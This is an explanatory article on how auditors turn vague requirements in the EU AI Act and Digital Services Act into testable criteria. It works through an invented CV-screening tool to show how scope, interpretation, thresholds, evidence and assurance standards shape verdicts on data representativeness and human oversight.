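# How auditors turn vague requirements for AI into testable criteria

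## Why are requirements for AI vague, and who has to make them precise?

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a requirement and ends in a verdict. The auditor can be an independent firm, an official testing body or a team inside the company that built the system. Many of the requirements come from laws, and a good number of these contain open terms, which are words that nobody can apply without judging degree, value or context.

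The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Article 10, in the current version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data behind such a system to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", through measures "commensurate with the risks", according to the Commission's *Article 14* page. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" against the systemic risks of their services, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*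 (2026).

Suppose an auditor examines a hiring tool whose developers trained it on 200,000 past applications, 31% of them from women. Whether the data pass depends on whether the auditor compares them with all adults, qualified workers, or the people who will actually apply. It also depends on which attributes count besides sex and how large a gap is tolerable. The gap may not matter if the tool ranks men and women equally well. Article 10 does not specify any of this, so the auditor has to look elsewhere for a criterion, meaning a condition that evidence can show is met or not met.

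Legislators can write testable clauses when they choose to. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, outside some police and border uses, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system (face recognition at a distance, for instance) until at least two people have separately confirmed it. An auditor can count the confirmations, but has to judge whether those people had "the necessary competence, training and authority", which the article also requires.

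*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) describes the primary goal of auditing as showing adherence to a predefined baseline. When a requirement uses a vague term, somebody has to write that baseline before an auditor can apply it. The paper comments on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and lists seven points that needed amendment or clarification. One of the two it stresses most is the need to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The law in force still contains vague terms: "sufficiently", "appropriate" and "proportionate".

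### Degree, value and context

Terms can be open for different reasons, and the reason determines what would close them.

The word "sufficiently" leaves the degree open. Everybody can agree on a scale, such as the difference between the share of women in the data and their share among applicants, and still lack a cut-off. More evidence will show more exactly where the system falls on that scale, but not where the cut-off is. A regulator could set one. A limit of five percentage points would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but every auditor could apply it.

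People disagree about how to measure whether a system is "fair". American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an audit of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found bias against defendants of colour. Among people who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that the program had wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

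Both can be right, as an invented example shows. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 go on to reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 200 do. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. The tool treats the groups alike on both measures, but it wrongly flags 75 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend (15%) and only 30 of the 800 in the second (under 4%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of these figures at once when the groups reoffend at different rates. Testing cannot show which figures must be equal for the tool to be fair, so somebody has to make that moral and political choice. "Responsible", a common word in company policies, is vaguer still, since people do not agree on which figures it refers to.

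Article 14 lists things an overseer must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate". The phrase is vague because, although there may well be a right answer in each case, that answer depends on the context. Stopping a CV-sorting tool delays the personnel department by an afternoon, but stopping an AI component in the middle of robot-assisted surgery could injure the patient, so a sensible stop procedure looks quite different. Criteria written for one type of use at a time might help, but a single number for all uses will not.

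Real clauses combine these kinds of vagueness. Whether a platform's measure against disinformation is "effective" is mostly a matter of degree. Whether it is "proportionate" depends on the platform and on a value judgment about how much lawful speech to lose in order to remove a given amount of falsehood.

### Why a legislator might prefer an open term

Some vagueness is unavoidable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording leaves unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of language and traced it to two limits on the people who write rules. They do not know which cases will arise, and because they have not imagined the toy car, they have not decided how to weigh quiet in the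 park against the pleasure of children.

The AI Act ran into the first limit before it became law. The Commission published its proposal in 2021, and the Council and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

Unlike the park rule, which is unclear only in borderline cases, "sufficiently representative" is deliberately vague even in ordinary ones. Hart also described how a legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and leave an expert body to specify what those words mean for each trade. He added that it may be best to hold back penalties until the expert body has done so, because otherwise firms must guess what the rule requires and find out only afterwards if they were wrong.

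In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed when it is cheaper to make a law precise in advance. He calls a law a rule if its content is set before people act, as in "do not drive above 55 miles per hour". He calls it a standard if a judge or official settles its content afterwards, for example by deciding whether somebody drove at an "excessive speed". (A technical standard, of the sort engineers write, functions as a rule in this sense.) Rules cost more to make because somebody must study the matter and settle it in advance. Standards cost more to use because everyone who wants to comply has to predict the later decision, often with paid advice, and the decision-maker has to work the matter out each time. In the simplest version, if a rule costs an extra amount F to write and saves an amount s each of the n times it is used, the rule is cheaper when n ×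 s is greater than F.

For AI, the comparison gives reasons for both rules and open terms. Article 10 applies to every provider of a high-risk system that uses data for training or testing, and the same questions recur, so the number of cases (n) is large, which favours rules. However, the systems range from exam scoring to surgery, so the legislator would need dozens of rules, and technical change would soon make them outdated. The effort of writing the rules (F) is therefore also large, and the legislator would have to keep repeating it. Open terms are also politically convenient, because parties who disagree about what is fair can still vote for a law that requires fairness.

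The EU put open terms in the AI Act and left the technical detail to documents that experts write later. The weakness of this plan is timing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and it postpones the high-risk duties. Delays in setting up national authorities were also part of the reason, so the postponement is not evidence about vagueness alone. Still, it is close to what Hart recommended, and it suggests that the EU's legislators did not think companies could sensibly work from the articles alone.

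### Who can fill the gap

Legislators have the first chance to make a term precise, since they can explain it in the law itself, but their explanations can be vague too. For example, a new ban in the Digital Omnibus covers AI systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. These terms are also open to interpretation, but the recital lists techniques, from data cleaning to output filters, that are more useful to an auditor.

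The European Commission, the EU's executive, has already issued guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system, according to its *AI Act* overview. Under the amended Act, it must also publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on data and oversight. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but member states must take them into account when they set and enforce penalties.

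Most of the detail should come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament note, the two bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on providers' quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

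Slow committees are only part of the explanation. Davenport (2025), who convenes the working group on data, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* why the group had left out the provision that lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias. The provision is a permission rather than a requirement, and the group lacked expertise and earlier work to build on. Davenport also asked how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". A year later the legislators moved the provision to a new Article 4a and kept both phrases.

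The provider, the party that develops a system and markets it under its own name, has to settle what the standards leave open. It also partly determines the requirements its data must meet. Article 10 sets requirements for data "in view of the intended purpose", and the Act defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, a definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that describes its product as ranking applicants for warehouse jobs in Poland needs data on that group of people. If it writes "recruitment" instead, it needs much more data.

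The auditor then has to reach a verdict using the existing criteria and supply any that are missing. The auditor's interpretive discretion is the freedom that the existing criteria leave.

Courts are the last to interpret the requirements, and their interpretation is final. National courts can refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the Court of Justice. That court can also cancel, reduce or increase the fines that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, imposes for the systems it supervises. But courts can rule only on cases brought to them, and nobody can breach the duties in Articles 10 and 14 before those duties apply. For the first years of the regime, auditors will have to interpret these articles without judgments to guide them.

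### Who the auditor is

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into service, it must go through a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes a notified body does the assessment. Notified bodies are organisations, often commercial testing or certification companies, that member states have designated for the task. In most of the areas the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself.

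| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute "common specifications"; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Education, hiring, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and the other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
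| AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the law on that product designates, which may be the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

The first two rows follow the European Commission's *Article 43* page. If the relevant standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has issued no common specifications, providers will have to use a notified body as their auditor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the auditor will instead be the market surveillance authority, a public regulator.

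The 2026 amendment made clear that a regulated product does not need an outside assessor just because it has a high-risk AI component. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

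In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, no outsider checks the system before it reaches the market, unless it also belongs to a regulated product with its own procedure. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how the provider does the check itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, uses its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process matches the documentation. The same company therefore defines the intended purpose, chooses the criterion for "sufficiently representative", gathers the evidence and decides whether the system complies.

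Staff who assess their own system know it better than any outside assessor, and they can fix what they find. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them so differently and partly because they rarely share the results. The other change Mökander and colleagues called for in 2021 was stronger safeguards on internal checks. The legislators allowed the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Capacity matters because a duty to hire an assessor is of little use when there are too few assessors.

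The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which the Commission, in its explanation of those rules, equates with the highest level of rigour and depth. The phrase comes from accountancy, where it means the high but not absolute confidence an auditor needs before giving a positive opinion. Under the weaker "limited assurance", the auditor reports only that nothing came up to suggest a problem.

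Reasonable assurance determines how strong the evidence must be, not what it must prove. An auditor can be very confident that a platform's new filter cut the spread of a certain kind of post by 30%, but still have no basis for calling the filter "effective" until somebody decides how large a reduction is enough. The platform audits will also matter for AI, because the 2026 amendment makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, mitigation duties and audits the first point of entry for examining AI systems built into very large platforms.

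### When the duties start

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which the legislators signed on 8 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

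Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, and so are further units of an unchanged type and model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to show that the tool's data were sufficiently representative.

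## How does an auditor get from a clause to a pass or a fail?

Suppose a company sells a tool that screens CVs for warehouse jobs (the example and its figures are invented). The company has tested the tool on 10,000 past applications that it kept out of the training data, and it knows which applicants recruiters invited to an interview. One ethnic group makes up 3.5% of the people who apply for these jobs but only 3.0% of the test records, or 300 people. The AI Act lets providers of hiring tools assess themselves, but this company also hires two independent firms to check whether the data are "sufficiently representative", as Article 10 requires.

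Auditor A finds that the group's share of the records is 14% lower than its share of applicants (0.5 divided by 3.5). Auditor A allows a shortfall of up to 20%, so the data pass. Auditor B wants enough records to estimate the tool's error rate for the group to within 5 percentage points. That takes about 385 records, and there are only 300, so the data fail.

Neither auditor has made a mistake, because competent auditors can defensibly choose differently at six choice points between the clause and the verdict. An auditor has to decide what is in scope, what the open term means, which measure will stand for it, what threshold to apply, how much evidence is enough, and how to combine the results.

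### Scope

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train a model, tune it (validation) and measure its performance (testing). In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider may meet the requirement in each data set or in a combination of them.

Suppose the 10,000 records were all the data the company had, and it kept only 1,000 of them for testing. About 30 of those would come from the group, and Auditor B's margin of error would grow from just under 6 points to about 18. Adding the training records back would enlarge the sample but overstate the model's performance, because models usually do better on examples they were trained on. Auditor A's result would be the same with 1,000 or 10,000 records, as long as the group's share stayed at 3.0%.

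The auditor also has to choose which groups to examine. Each additional split, such as by age or disability, leaves fewer records per group.

An auditor who looked only at the data would miss some problems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes, for example, a hiring tool that shows candidates page by page, so that those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter.

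Sometimes access determines the scope of an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that when Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics in 2021, they examined a single product because they could not get access to other tools. The same review describes an audit of melanoma-detection systems that measured only how well the model classified images. A reader could easily mistake such a result for a verdict on the whole system.

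Accountants have rules against some abuses of scope. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts. An auditor who follows it must turn down an engagement if the client's limits on the work would make it impossible to reach a conclusion, unless the law requires the engagement. Once work has begun, the auditor may not change the terms without a reasonable justification. If the terms do change, the auditor may not disregard evidence from before the change. Under these rules, the CV company could not drop the ethnic group from the audit just because the first results looked bad.

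### Meaning

Auditors can use lawyers' standard methods for interpreting vague terms. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a developer can rely on the code to help show that it complies, but does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

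Commitment 8 of the code concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, the company must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" resources for the people who hold them, and Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a "healthy" risk culture.

The Commission's report uses three methods of interpretation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. Systematic interpretation looks at the surrounding text and related law. Teleological, or purposive, interpretation looks at the provision's purpose. The report also considers two general principles of EU law. Under proportionality, a duty should not impose a greater burden than its aim requires. Under *effet utile* ("useful effect"), an interpreter should prefer a reading that makes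 the provision work in practice.

The phrase "appropriate resources" shows how these methods work. A dictionary defines "appropriate" as little more than "suitable", but the rest of the measure lists staff, money, access to information and computing power. A company that gives its risk team a generous budget but no computing power has therefore left out one of the listed resources. Since the purpose is to let the team manage risk, an auditor can reasonably check whether it can run its own tests before a launch. An auditor applying *effet utile* would be reluctant to accept a team that exists only on paper. Proportionality is a reason not to make a developer with 80 employees copy the risk department of one with 8,000.

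The report uses its legal analysis to set implementation priorities for all three measures and to develop a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it says most needs clarification. Measure 8.1 also suits a checklist because an auditor can see whether a named person holds each responsibility. A checklist for a "healthy" culture would be much harder to write. Even a good checklist depends on a legal interpretation of the measure, so an auditor who interprets it differently will want different items.

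Both auditors of the CV tool can use these methods to defend themselves. Ordinary usage supports Auditor A, because a representative sample has a make-up that resembles the population it comes from, and "sufficiently" allows for some difference.

Auditor B can rely on the surrounding text. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and Article 13 requires the instructions for a system to state, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups. Providers cannot do either reliably with too few records. The purpose of the article also supports Auditor B, because even data that matched the applicants perfectly would include only 350 records from the group, too few to estimate the error rate to within 5 points.

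But Auditor A can reasonably reply that a small company may be unable to collect enough applications from a small group. If a group made up 0.2% of applicants, a company that collected applications as they came in would need 192,500 of them to get 385 from that group. Proportionality therefore counts against Auditor B's reading, unless the company can seek out extra records from small groups. The methods of interpretation rule out some readings, such as the idea that a data set is representative simply because it is large, but they don't show whether Auditor A's or Auditor B's reading is correct.

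### Measure

Once auditors know what a term means, they need criteria to check the system against. Lam and colleagues, most of whom worked at the audit firm BABL AI, propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider checks whether a system meets every criterion in a set. The system complies only if it meets them all, and auditors must be able to obtain enough evidence to form an "unambiguous opinion" on each one. The criteria must be standardised and public, the auditors must have standard training and accreditation, and at least some results must be public.

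The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews the company's documents and forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report states whether the system met each criterion and whether it passed overall.

In Lam and colleagues' version, the company does the testing and the auditor verifies it. They argue that this is more efficient, and that auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge their own work. They accept that having auditors run the tests may guard better against rubber-stamping. Another drawback of verification is that the company makes most of the choices first, and an auditor may find it easier to accept a defensible choice than to insist on a different one.

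Lam and colleagues try out the method on New York City's law on bias audits for hiring tools. They derive 14 criteria. Eight concern the statistical comparison of groups that the law prescribes, and six concern governance and risk assessment, which the law does not mention. They include these six because they doubt that a company without governance and risk assessment can produce a reliable comparison. This interpretation is based on the law's purpose, and another auditor could defensibly use only the other eight criteria.

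Open terms are also hard to remove from the criteria. The company must define what counts as a positive outcome for an applicant, such as an interview or a job offer, and the auditor must judge whether that definition is appropriate. Lam and colleagues compare such decisions to the "choice moments" that qualitative researchers describe. One of the 14 criteria requires the risk assessment to demonstrate "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether it does.

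*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) maps the Act's legal requirements onto things an assessor can check. It groups the duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings, splits these into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which checks a process or document, or a test, which examines the system's behavior or properties. Each targets the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. The activities draw on international standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and research papers.

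An auditor who starts from this mapping is less likely to overlook something. For instance, it shows that a log of changes to a data set and a test for bias are separate evidence, and that good results on one do not make up for the absence of the other. The mapping is much less helpful for deciding what counts as good enough. It classifies 53 of its 66 activities as controls and only 13 as tests.

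Two of the activities directly concern representative data. In one, the assessor evaluates whether somebody has examined the data sets for "representation gaps". A company could meet the literal wording by finding a huge gap and recording it, even if it did nothing about it. In the other, the assessor confirms that sampling ensures "balanced representation", which could mean something different from "representative". Suppose the CV company balanced its 10,000 records by taking 1,000 from each of ten ethnic groups. Auditor B would pass the data, because every group would have far more than 385 records. Auditor A would have to fail the data if one of the groups made up 40% of applicants, because its 10% share of the records would be 75% below its share of applicants.

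Buscemi and colleagues apply the mapping to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. For this system, the check for representation gaps becomes a statement that the attack data "were balanced to ensure representative detection performance". That is sensible for cyberattacks but has little to do with fairness between groups of people. Buscemi and colleagues intend the mapping to be adapted in this way and describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They did not test whether assessors who use it agree more often, but other researchers have measured disagreement over Article 10.

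### Threshold

The AI Act contains neither Auditor A's 20% nor Auditor B's 5 points. An American auditor might find 20% familiar, because under US guidelines on employee selection, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of discrimination. But that rule is about how often employers select people, and doesn't show that 20% is the right tolerance for the make-up of a data set.

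Small changes would reverse both verdicts. The data would fail Auditor A's test if the permitted shortfall were 10%, and pass Auditor B's if the permitted margin of error were 6 points.

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose, so a provider has to commit to a threshold before it sees the results. The rule is about testing the system, so it applies more clearly to an error rate than to the make-up of the data, but an auditor could sensibly follow it for both. Otherwise, an auditor who calculates a shortfall of 14% may be tempted to decide afterwards that 20% is acceptable. A provider can still choose a lenient threshold in advance.

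The auditor can also compare the tool with its competitors, because Article 8 requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most competing tools reported error rates for each group to within 3 percentage points, which takes 1,068 records per group, a test with only 300 per group would look poor. This comparison works only if competitors publish comparable figures, and even then the whole industry may have low standards.

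### Evidence

Auditor A's verdict depends on knowing that the group makes up 3.5% of applicants. The company may not record ethnicity, so suppose the figure comes from a voluntary survey of 2,000 applicants. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 4.3%. If it is above 3.75%, the shortfall is more than 20% and the data fail. Estimating the share to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 21,000 responses, and even then the people who declined to answer might differ from those who answered.

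Auditor B has made some assumptions that are not obvious. The usual formula for the number of records needed is n = z²p(1 − p)/d², where d is the permitted margin of error, p is the assumed error rate and z depends on how confident the auditor wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). Auditor B does not know the error rate in advance, so it cautiously assumes 50%, which requires the most records. Other reasonable assumptions would allow the data to pass.

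| Confidence | Assumed error rate | Margin of error | Records needed | Verdict on 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5 points | 385 | Fail |
| 95% | 20% | 5 points | 246 | Pass |
| 90% | 50% | 5 points | 271 | Pass |
| 95% | 50% | 6 points | 267 | Pass |

The required level of assurance affects how much work the auditor must do. For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and check whether the company has implemented them. The auditor must do more than ask the staff responsible, so an auditor giving reasonable assurance on the CV tool could not simply accept the data team's account of how it selected the 10,000 records. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider the process that produced the information. In both cases, the standard lets the auditor use professional judgment to decide which checks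 to do and how extensive they should be.

Auditors also disagree about what kind of evidence to collect. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes audits of two companies that sell candidate-screening products. At Pymetrics, the auditors examined the code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. At HireVue, the consultancy ORCAA reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Testing code can uncover a flaw that nobody at the company knows about, and interviews can show that recruiters use the tool in a way its developers never intended.

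Few auditors have all the skills this takes, so an accountant may bring in a statistician. ISAE 3000 requires the accountant to evaluate the statistician's competence and objectivity, and whether the work is adequate. The IAASB's (2026) amendments on using external experts take effect for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

Somebody has to decide when there has been enough testing. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the developers of the most advanced models make such decisions themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and do not have to disclose them as decisions. Test results are hard to interpret without this information. For example, ten clean results are weaker evidence if the developer ran 40 tests and chose which ones to report.

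### Verdict

An audit usually produces many results, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the results themselves. If Auditor A and Auditor B worked together, the data would fail if they had to pass both tests, but would pass if either test were enough to show that they are representative.

An auditor who requires every group to pass can fail acceptable data by chance. Suppose the auditor examines 12 groups, the data are acceptable for all of them, and sampling error gives each group a 5% chance of failing anyway. If these errors are independent, at least one group will fail 46% of the time. Averaging the results avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants could be missing from the data entirely and barely affect an average weighted by size.

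The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet every requirement that applies to them, so excellent human oversight cannot make up for unrepresentative data. Auditors have more freedom in judging a single requirement. For risk management, Article 9 requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify how to derive the overall risk from the individual ones.

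Accountants can reach conclusions other than a pass or a fail. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor adds up the errors the client has not corrected, apart from clearly trivial ones, and considers whether they are material, meaning large enough to influence the people who rely on the report. The auditor can then give a clean conclusion, a qualified one (acceptable except for a stated problem) or an adverse one, or decline to give one. A qualified conclusion might suit the CV company's data best, because the group's share of the data is close to its share of applicants, but there are too few records to say how well the tool works for the group. Many AI audits also avoid a simple verdict. In the review by Davis and colleagues, only 34.5% of the 58 documents described an audit that produced a pass, a fail or some other category.

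### Suitable criteria

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must also determine before accepting an engagement whether the criteria have five characteristics. The table applies these characteristics to the two auditors of the CV tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Auditor A: shortfall of at most 20% | Auditor B: error rate to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps readers of the report make decisions | Shows whether the data resemble the applicants, but not whether the tool works for them | Shows whether anyone can measure the tool's errors, but not whether there are few of them |
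| Completeness | Leaves out nothing that would be likely to affect those decisions | Ignores the number of records | Ignores the make-up of the data as a whole |
| Reliability | Lets different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Good, if they use the same figure for applicants | Good, if they make the same statistical assumptions |
| Neutrality | Is free from bias | Doubtful if the auditor chose 20% after seeing the data | Doubtful if the auditor chose 5 points after seeing the data |
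| Understandability | Gives results that readers can understand | Easy | Harder for readers without statistics |

The phrase "sufficiently representative" would probably fail on reliability on its own, because it led two competent auditors to opposite verdicts. If the client could not supply better criteria, an accountant would have to refuse the engagement unless the law required it, in which case the accountant could not claim to have followed ISAE 3000. An accountant who discovered the problem after accepting the engagement would have to consider withdrawing, and could not give a clean conclusion if they stayed.

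This prevents auditors from giving an authoritative-looking opinion on a question that nobody has defined. But both auditors could make their criteria suitable fairly easily, by setting their assumptions in advance and reporting what their measures leave out, and they would still disagree. In ISAE 3000, reliability means that auditors who apply the same criterion get similar results, not that they choose the same criterion.

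The standard does require the criteria to be available to the people who will use the report. If both auditors of the CV tool complied, a reader could at least see that they had answered different questions.

### Responsible data use

A company can use representative data irresponsibly, for example by taking it without permission. An auditor checking a company's promise of "responsible data use" cannot simply interpret Article 10, because the word "responsible" does not appear in it. But the article lists topics that a provider's data practices must cover, including the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting personal data, labelling, and assumptions about what the data measure. It also requires those practices to be "appropriate for the intended purpose".

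Origin is fairly easy to check. An auditor could choose 50 of the CV company's records at random and trace each to its source. If all 50 can be traced, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the full set are untraceable. Buscemi and colleagues include similar checks, such as whether a company logs changes to its data and tracks versions. But if the records come from a website where people posted their CVs to look for work, the auditor still has to judge whether it is acceptable to use those CVs to build a commercial screening tool, even if their origin is perfectly documented.

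Article 10 does not mention consent. Buscemi and colleagues take it from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which also allows companies to process personal data on other grounds. An assessor following their mapping checks whether people gave explicit consent for a specific purpose and whether the company logged it. Counting the log entries is much easier than telling whether applicants felt free to refuse, especially if they thought they would be rejected for refusing.

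Labels are the descriptions or outcomes attached to each record, from which a model learns. Auditors can test some labels by asking two people to label the same 500 CVs and measuring how often they agree. But in the CV company's data, the label is whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. If recruiters unfairly rejected members of the ethnic group, the labels would record those decisions accurately. A tool that learned to copy the recruiters would then have a low error rate when measured against those labels.

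This is a serious problem for Auditor B, who measures error as disagreement with the recruiters. More records would make that measurement more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether the tool favors suitable applicants. The company could compare the tool's rankings with people's later job performance, but it would have no performance data for the applicants it rejected. Article 10 requires the company to write down its assumption that an invitation indicates suitability. An auditor can check that it has done so, but whether the assumption is fair is a matter of judgment.

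The data also have to fit the purpose. Article 10 requires providers to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. An auditor could compare the tool's error rate on applications from 2019 with its error rate on recent ones, or compare results in Poland and Spain. These comparisons can't show whether a CV is a good basis for choosing warehouse workers, which a responsible company would also have to consider.

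### How often auditors share a standard

A shared, detailed standard would settle many of these choices in advance. In 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the people and organisations involved in AI auditing, reported few widely adopted standards and little consensus on how to design and conduct an audit. Its first recommendation was to require independent audits against clearly defined standards.

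The review by Davis and colleagues suggests that auditors still had few standards or methods in common two years later. It covers 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how a system works with its surroundings or with other systems. Fewer than 5% of the documents, so at most two, referred to an established standard or certification. The audits assessed 33 qualities, such as robustness, transparency and fairness, and used more than 28 approaches. Many of the documents did refer to laws and general principles, including the AI Act, so auditors often had the same vague requirements in mind even though they checked them in different ways.

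The figure does not measure how often commercial auditors use standards. About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The searches mostly covered academic databases and ended in November 2024, before any harmonised standards for the AI Act existed.

Even a shared document may not be enough if it leaves the main choices open. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a common code of practice, which the Commission uses even when it assesses developers who have not signed. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that the requirements leave developers considerable discretion. Their evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

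## How can an auditor tell whether human oversight is effective?

The company that sells the CV tool must also show that people can oversee it "effectively", as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. An auditor checking this has to judge people as well as software, and a recruiter who is careful on a quiet day may approve everything when busy.

Under the same article, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It can do so in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also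 leaves good outputs alone, ideally so that person and system do better together than either would alone. The auditor needs to know which of these the provider is claiming, because a recruiter who can switch off a broken CV tool may still be bad at noticing a single unfair ranking.

The person's place in the process also matters. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a "gate" and a "switch". A recruiter is a gate if the CV tool cannot reject anybody without their approval, and a switch if the tool sends rejections by itself unless they step in within 24 hours. Baum and Laux treat the oversight that the law demands as a form of the switch role, but add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to intervene. A signature under every rejection is weak evidence that the person who signed would have stopped a bad one.

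### The five abilities in Article 14

The provider must supply the system so that overseers can do five things. An auditor can check each one by inspecting a document or a feature (a paper check) or by watching what people do (a performance test). The tests in the table are examples for the CV tool.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Paper check | Performance test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice malfunctions | Training records, and instructions that list known weaknesses | Feed in applications with the work history missing, and time how long the recruiter takes to notice |
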